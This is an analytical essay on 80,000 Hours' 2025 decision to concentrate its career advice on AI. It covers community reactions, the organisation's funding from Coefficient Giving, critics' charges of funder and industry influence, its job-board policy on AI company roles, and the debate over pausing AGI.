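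Romain, who managed the French translation of the career guide, was one of those people. He found 80,000 Hours while looking for ways to do good in his career, and was quite sure he would have skipped a site about AI. He later came to see existential risk as a top priority and gave the largest share of his donations to AI. This is only an anecdote, but it describes how a broad site can help AI, a benefit that an hour-by-hour comparison of topics would miss. Chana Messinger, who runs the video programme, agreed that losing newcomers was "definitely a hit", but thought it was worth it overall. She and Koehler also thought AI seemed less abstract to the public than before, and Koehler hoped its urgency would attract older readers.

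An organiser of a University of Chicago group said it would probably stop sending members of its introductory course to 80,000 Hours for individual advice. The 80,000 Hours staff suggested offering students a choice of advisers and using the general career guide with a warning about its authors' priorities. Another organiser already planned to keep using the guide but reserve the job board mainly for students interested in AI.

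Several people asked why 80,000 Hours did not create a separate AI brand and leave the old one alone. It had considered a second website, but Koehler leaned weakly towards changing the existing one. She said a new organisation would take too long to build, and that being cause-impartial meant telling readers which problems the staff thought most pressing. The delay is a good argument against a new organisation if time is short. Cause-impartiality is a reason to be open about the ranking of problems, but 80,000 Hours could have done that just as easily with two sites.

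Nick Laing, another commenter, objected as much to the announcement as to the decision. He thought the staff had left out the most serious downsides, such as a narrower way into the movement for newcomers and the effect on people who worked on other causes. His criticism was partly unfair, because the staff had written that other areas would become more neglected and that their bet might fail, but they had not discussed newcomers. Bowerman apologised for the hurt, and Koehler, who had reviewed the post, wished she had done more to show that the staff understood the downsides.

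Some readers preferred the new position because it was more candid. 80,000 Hours had favoured AI for years, and one commenter thought it much better to say so than to give "the mere appearance of openness". A student who applies for advice now has a clearer idea of what to expect.

The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement as a whole, saw the shift as an application of the movement's principles. The chief of staff to its chief executive wrote that the centre would continue to promote those principles rather than one cause, and might disagree with 80,000 Hours about some of the details. The centre expected to help fill some of the gaps left by the shift.

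In October 2025 MacAskill took a position between the two camps. He wanted the movement to make the transition to a world with AGI a major focus, including neglected questions such as the welfare of AI systems and the concentration of power, while continuing its work on global health and animal welfare. He thought it would be a mistake for everyone in the movement to commit to AI, partly because he saw a reasonable chance that AI would not surpass humans within ten years. However, he was writing about the movement as a whole, which can stay broad even if one organisation, such as 80,000 Hours, specialises in AI.

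The July 2026 decision raised the question of replacement again, this time for job seekers. When a forum user asked how the job boards differed, Barnes recommended 80,000 Hours to people who expect transformative AI in the coming years, and the other boards to people who are unsure. Barnes apologised for the inconvenience of recommending several boards, but was glad that each had its own philosophy. This answer helps people who already have a view about AI timelines, but newcomers probably don't, and they would once have gone to 80,000 Hours to form one.

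### What would make 80,000 Hours change course

When it announced the shift, 80,000 Hours said it planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong, such as new information about how AI is developing or about its own ability to help. One forum commenter urged it to publish specific conditions for returning to a broader focus, such as annual investment in AI falling below a certain amount or models not reaching a chosen benchmark by 2030.

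The staff do not seem to have published any such signs. The review of 2023 to mid-2025 contains none, and neither does the update for late 2025, which was still the newest entry on 80,000 Hours' *Organisational reviews* page in September 2026. The job board post has none either, although Barnes continued to list jobs in macrostrategy and effective altruism partly so that people would keep asking where they can do the most good.

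Wiblin expects 2028 to 2032 to be critical because AI companies can still grow quickly by taking chips, electricity and staff from other uses, and by about 2032 there will be much less left to take. If AGI has not arrived by then, he expects slower progress. That period would suit a test, and 80,000 Hours could say now what it would do if AGI has not arrived by the end of it. So far, it has removed jobs from its job board in response to faster progress and changed a date on its website in response to later forecasts.

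## Whether evidence, funders or ties to AI companies drove the change

80,000 Hours says it moved towards AI because of the arguments and the speed of AI progress. A sceptic could reply that the staff may have followed their main funder, which cares a great deal about AI, or their social circle. Staff, advisers and funders mostly come from the same small movement, and people who talk mainly to each other tend to reach the same conclusions.

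These explanations predict different orders of events. If staff followed the arguments, they would have taken AI seriously before anyone paid them to, and would have changed course whether new evidence strengthened or weakened the case for AI. If they followed the funder, they would have made their biggest changes after large grants or after the funder changed its own priorities. If their social circle mattered most, staff, advisers and the funder would have changed their minds at about the same time, and before outsiders who had the same evidence.

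### Who has paid for 80,000 Hours

In 2016, 80,000 Hours had about five staff and an income of $460,000, according to its *Financial accounts*. By 2024 it had 31 staff and an income of $12.7 million.

Most of the new money came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its main funders are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Open Philanthropy lists 13 grants to 80,000 Hours from 2017 to 2025, worth $39.4 million in total. Up to 2024, they compare with 80,000 Hours' income as follows:

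| Year | Income ($ million) | Listed grants ($ million) | Grants as a share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2.03 | 1.13 | 55% |
| 2018 | 1.63 | 0.51 | 31% |
| 2019 | 7.18 | 4.80 | 67% |
| 2020 | 5.21 | 3.46 | 66% |
| 2021 | 1.21 | 0 | 0% |
| 2022 | 4.72 | 4.25 | 90% |
| 2023 | 17.80 | 15.92 | 89% |
| 2024 | 12.74 | 6.60 | 52% |
| Total | 52.52 | 36.66 | 70% |

An overall share of 80% would therefore be too high, although the funder's share was above 80% in 2022 and 2023. The yearly shares are rough because 80,000 Hours may not have counted each grant as income in the year it was awarded.

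The donor list gives a similar total. According to 80,000 Hours' *Our donors*, the organisation had received about £45 million by January 2026, including "over £20 million", or at least 44%, from Coefficient Giving. But the 13 grants on Coefficient Giving's own list come to about £31 million, or 69%, at the exchange rate of a May 2023 grant. The true share may be a little higher, since that list stops in 2025 and the funder also gave in 2026. The next largest donor, who is anonymous, gave between £1 million and £2 million.

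Nine of the 13 grants, worth $28.8 million, were for general support, which 80,000 Hours could spend on any of its programmes. The other four, worth $10.6 million, were for marketing. The latest was for $2.7 million, almost the whole marketing budget for 2025. AI does not appear in any of the grant titles.

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and his trading firm, Alameda Research, gave at most about 1% of the £45 million total. He gave between £100,000 and £400,000 before 2017, and Alameda gave between £50,000 and £100,000 in 2018 and 2019. FTX itself is not on the donor list, although several donors on the list are anonymous.

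FTX's collapse in 2022 affected 80,000 Hours more through a change of leadership. Howie Lempel, then chief executive, left to run the UK arm of the parent charity, Effective Ventures, and an interim replacement served until Niel Bowerman took over in January 2024. 80,000 Hours reported that the uncertainty had made long-term planning harder, and that it had only been stable enough to develop its strategic focus since Bowerman's appointment. This may help explain why the shift came in 2025 rather than a year or two earlier.

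### Whether the money came first

80,000 Hours ranked AI first before Coefficient Giving had given it any money. Its staff were publishing on existential risk around the time of the 2011 banker campaign, and published a career review of AI safety research in 2015. Its early donors included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a prominent funder of work on existential risk, but he has given no more than £400,000 in total.

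However, the first large grant came soon after the ranking. Open Philanthropy (2017) published the $1.125 million grant in May 2017, but its staff had recorded forecasts about it on 16 December 2016 and had followed 80,000 Hours' work for several years. 80,000 Hours' staff may well have known in 2016 that a very large donor was interested.

Open Philanthropy's main stated reason for the grant was 80,000 Hours' record of changing career plans, and none of its stated reasons concerned AI. By its own count, 80,000 Hours had caused about 1,500 changes at an average cost of £472 each, using a unit roughly equal in value to one pledge to give a tenth of income. Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, was fairly confident that at least half of these were meaningful and valuable. Open Philanthropy also thought some of 80,000 Hours' documents were "salesy" and gave the organisation too much credit.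 Its follow-up questions were about hiring, fundraising, marketing, the number of career changes and the quality of the writing, but not about which problems people went to work on.

Beckstead valued the largest career changes somewhat more than 80,000 Hours did, and the smallest somewhat less. The organisation's turn towards priority paths in 2017 produced more of the changes he valued most, which fits the idea that the funder had influence. But 80,000 Hours already counted a top-rated change as worth ten pledges, so it had its own reasons to want more of them.

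At first, Open Philanthropy also limited how much 80,000 Hours depended on it. It capped its next grant at the amount 80,000 Hours raised from other donors in 2017, and paid $510,000 under that rule. It cannot have kept to that rule for long, since in 2022 and 2023 it gave eight or nine times as much as all other donors combined.

80,000 Hours did not narrow its work in those two years, as would be expected if dependence on the funder had pushed it towards AI. It released a new edition of its general career guide in 2023 and later raised factory farming in its ranking. As late as 2024, most of its podcast episodes were not about AI. It announced the shift on 20 March 2025, after the funder's share of its income had fallen to about half. It had received a $2.7 million marketing grant the month before, according to Longterm Wiki's *80,000 Hours — Marketing (2025)*, but it had also received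 marketing grants in 2022 and 2023 without a comparable change of direction.

The possibility that the funder's priorities influenced the change is harder to dismiss. In 2018, Open Philanthropy described its support for 80,000 Hours as part of an interest in effective altruism. By May 2023, it was funding 80,000 Hours to build "the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction". 80,000 Hours narrowed its own work about two years later, as one would expect if it were following the funder. Open Philanthropy's current list puts all 13 grants, including the early ones, under the catastrophic risk heading, so the list alone doesn't show that the funder's description of its support changed.

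But the evidence about AI was changing over the same period. Between March 2022 and March 2025, the Metaculus forecast for AGI moved about 26 years closer. Chana Messinger, who joined the staff just before the announcement, said that 80,000 Hours had been discussing the change for more than a year, which puts the start at about the time Bowerman became chief executive. Bowerman told critics that he had come into effective altruism through global health. That is consistent with his having changed his mind, though it is only his own account.

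80,000 Hours responded unevenly to later evidence. When AI timelines lengthened, it only put a new date in the announcement, and when progress sped up, it made cuts to its job board. People who follow evidence can reasonably respond more to bad news than to a short delay, but people committed to a conclusion would do the same.

### Shared beliefs and financial influence

Timing cannot show whether funding changed anyone's mind, because a funder worried about AI will look for organisations that already share its concern, which then receive money and grow. Funding can also have a large effect without changing beliefs, because it affects which of these organisations can afford to hire. 80,000 Hours might have ranked AI first without Coefficient Giving, but it would almost certainly have been much smaller.

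Private correspondence about grants would be better evidence, as would a public disagreement in which 80,000 Hours went against the funder's wishes. The closest public example is a decision about marketing a few months after the 2025 grant. 80,000 Hours concluded that its paid advertising wasn't attracting promising users cheaply enough, and planned to cut marketing from about $3 million a year to about $1 million. The staff were evidently willing to reduce an activity the funder had just supported, but this doesn't show what they would do if they disagreed with the funder about AI.

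Coefficient Giving also funds global health. In 2025 it gave about $150 million to global health and development, compared with nearly $490 million for long-term and existential risks, according to Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026). It has a separate programme for careers, which *Updates on Open Philanthropy’s Effective Giving & Careers program* (Basnak and Snowden, 2025) says aims to help people use their donations and careers to improve human and animal lives. Coefficient Giving's plans for 2026 included a call for proposals from careers organisations.

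Coefficient Giving as a whole had no obvious reason to want career advice on global health to disappear, but the money for 80,000 Hours comes from its work on catastrophic risks. If 80,000 Hours returned to global health, it would probably have to persuade a different programme to fund it or find other donors. That gives it a financial reason to keep its present focus, even if nobody has put pressure on it. This is an inference from how the grants are organised, and there is no public evidence that anyone at 80,000 Hours has acted on this incentive.

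The overlap in opinion is better documented. 80,000 Hours lists Coefficient Giving among the sources for its rankings, and the first version of its scoring framework came from Coefficient Giving. When 80,000 Hours revised its problem list in June 2025, it reordered the problems to match the current views of researchers in what it called "the global catastrophic risk community". Coefficient Giving pays 80,000 Hours to help that community grow. 80,000 Hours therefore recruits people into a community whose opinions help decide which problems it recruits for.

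Few people who think catastrophic risks are overrated will join the field that studies them, so agreement within the field is weaker evidence than agreement among people with different starting points. The researchers may still be right, and specialists in these risks are sensible people to ask about them. Staff also move between organisations in the same network. Messinger, for example, came from the Centre for Effective Altruism.

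People outside the circle share some of the concern, including many of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey, most of whom have no connection with 80,000 Hours. But the researchers were not comparing AI with malaria or advising a careers organisation on how to divide its time. The social circle is a poor explanation for the staff's worry about AI, but a better one for their willingness to set nearly everything else aside.

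### Critics of the movement's money

Several critics made broader charges against effective altruism in the autumn of 2026. In the Jacobin article, Jacob Davis argues that the movement's money mostly supports a self-selecting community around the technology industry, with much of the AI safety funding going to conferences, think tanks and fellowships for people who already belong. Davis also argues that AI safety no longer meets the movement's own tests, because nobody has a reliable technical plan for safe AI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has just sold shares to the public at an enormous valuation.

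Davis bases the charge on grant figures, and 80,000 Hours' record partly supports it. A funder inside the movement has supplied most of the organisation's income and has said it wants the community to grow. The figures show where the money went, but Davis has to infer the purpose. Those 13 grants would look the same if everyone involved sincerely thought AI was the most urgent problem. Since 2017, staff have also given between £400,000 and £1 million of their salaries back to 80,000 Hours, which would be odd if they saw it mainly as a source of comfortable jobs.

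Émile Torres, a former longtermist who is now among the movement's harshest critics, focuses on individuals. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, writes that MacAskill had lunch with Bankman-Fried in 2012 and persuaded him to earn to give. Bankman-Fried is now serving a 25-year prison sentence. MacAskill co-founded 80,000 Hours, and earning to give was its best-known early advice. The donor list confirms the financial link. But Torres is criticizing advice that 80,000 Hours had largely moved away from by 2017, and the episode does little to explain the turn to AI.

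Torres also expects Anthropic's sale of shares to bring billions of dollars into the movement, and describes the company as "basically an EA organization". If some of that money reached 80,000 Hours, the organisation would have a financial interest in a company whose jobs it advertises. So far this is a prediction, and no AI company appears on the donor list. 80,000 Hours says it has not accepted corporate donations in exchange for promotion. Anthropic went public 20 months after the 2025 announcement, so proceeds from the sale cannot have paid for the shift. Future donations from the company's staff would be a stronger reason for concern, and outsiders would find them hard to trace because the donor list includes anonymous entries.

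In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that effective altruists are now too entangled with AI companies and too willing to let AI take charge of the future, and wants humanists to lead instead. Applying the charge of entanglement to 80,000 Hours relies on inference from its place in the movement. The organisation also has a more direct connection with AI companies, because it helps people get jobs in them.

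### Sending people to AI companies

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller criticized this practice in a comment on 80,000 Hours' announcement in March 2025. He supported more emphasis on AI risk, but thought 80,000 Hours had done a lot of harm by encouraging talented young people to join AI companies and improve them from within. He wrote that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had all hired people from the movement and kept racing towards AGI. He thought the recruits had made the companies look responsible without making them safer.

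This is almost the opposite of the complaint that 80,000 Hours cares too much about AI. As evidence, Miller cites the industry's general record of improving AI systems much faster than anyone has learned to control them. That record is real, but it doesn't show what would have happened if safety-minded people had stayed away from the companies. The companies might have moved just as fast and done less safety research. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind does such research, though that doesn't answer the point about credibility.

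The staff member who replied to Miller under the announcement did not address the charge about past recruits. In another exchange, Miller complained that the job board listed dozens of posts at AI companies, including some outside safety. Barnes answered that the policy was not to list jobs advancing AI capabilities at the leading companies, and asked which listings had broken it. The board is meant to include only jobs that can make a real contribution to safety. Barnes added that staff would not list a job they thought harmful just because a better person might do less damage in it, or a job that would do good only if done badly.

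These rules are stricter than Miller's complaint suggests, but they depend on staff being able to tell safety work from work that makes products more powerful. Davis argues that the two often go together, citing the training of models on human feedback. Readers also have to understand the risks for themselves. One commenter pointed out that the board describes its listings as "handpicked", which encourages people to assume every job on it does good.

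In its announcement, 80,000 Hours named AI companies as places where a person can accidentally do a lot of harm. It advised anyone in such a role to constantly check whether their work was having a positive effect. It did not tell everyone to apply to these companies or to avoid them.

Advice about jobs at for-profit companies has also affected the organisation's legal structure. When 80,000 Hours left Effective Ventures in April 2025, it split into a charity and a separate non-profit company. A staff member told forum readers that some of its work, such as advising someone considering a for-profit job, falls outside what the UK regulator considers clearly charitable. The charity funds only clearly charitable work. Its legal purposes, listed on the Charity Commission's *80,000 HOURS FOUNDATION* page, include careers advice for people up to 25 and research into the causes of poverty, and do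 not mention AI. Lawyers draft such purposes to fit recognised categories, so they are weak evidence of what the staff think most important.

Miller also objected to the phrase "helping the transition to AGI go well", because it implies there is a safe path. Miller saw no good argument that researchers could make AGI reliably safe in the time available, or that governments could agree on and enforce treaties soon enough. If there is no safe path, in Miller's view, 80,000 Hours should campaign to stop AGI rather than prepare people for its arrival.

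The staff member replied that people at 80,000 Hours were much less pessimistic. They thought technical success was far from guaranteed but not that unlikely, and doubted that a global treaty was strictly necessary. Working out how a long pause could succeed would fall within the new strategy. But the staff member thought campaigning for the whole world to give up such a commercially exciting technology was a bad strategy, because it was very unlikely to happen.

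Bowerman gave a similar answer to Greg Colbourn, another commenter who wanted a pause. He wrote that more time would be very useful but an effective pause would be hard to achieve, and that he probably thought catastrophe less likely than Colbourn did. Colbourn replied that a safe transition looked even harder than a pause, and that people in the movement had never properly justified their lower estimates. Neither offered a calculation. Their disagreement affects the advice a good deal, since someone who shares Colbourn's view would send graduates to campaign for a treaty, whereas Bowerman's view might justify sending them to a safety team at an AI company.
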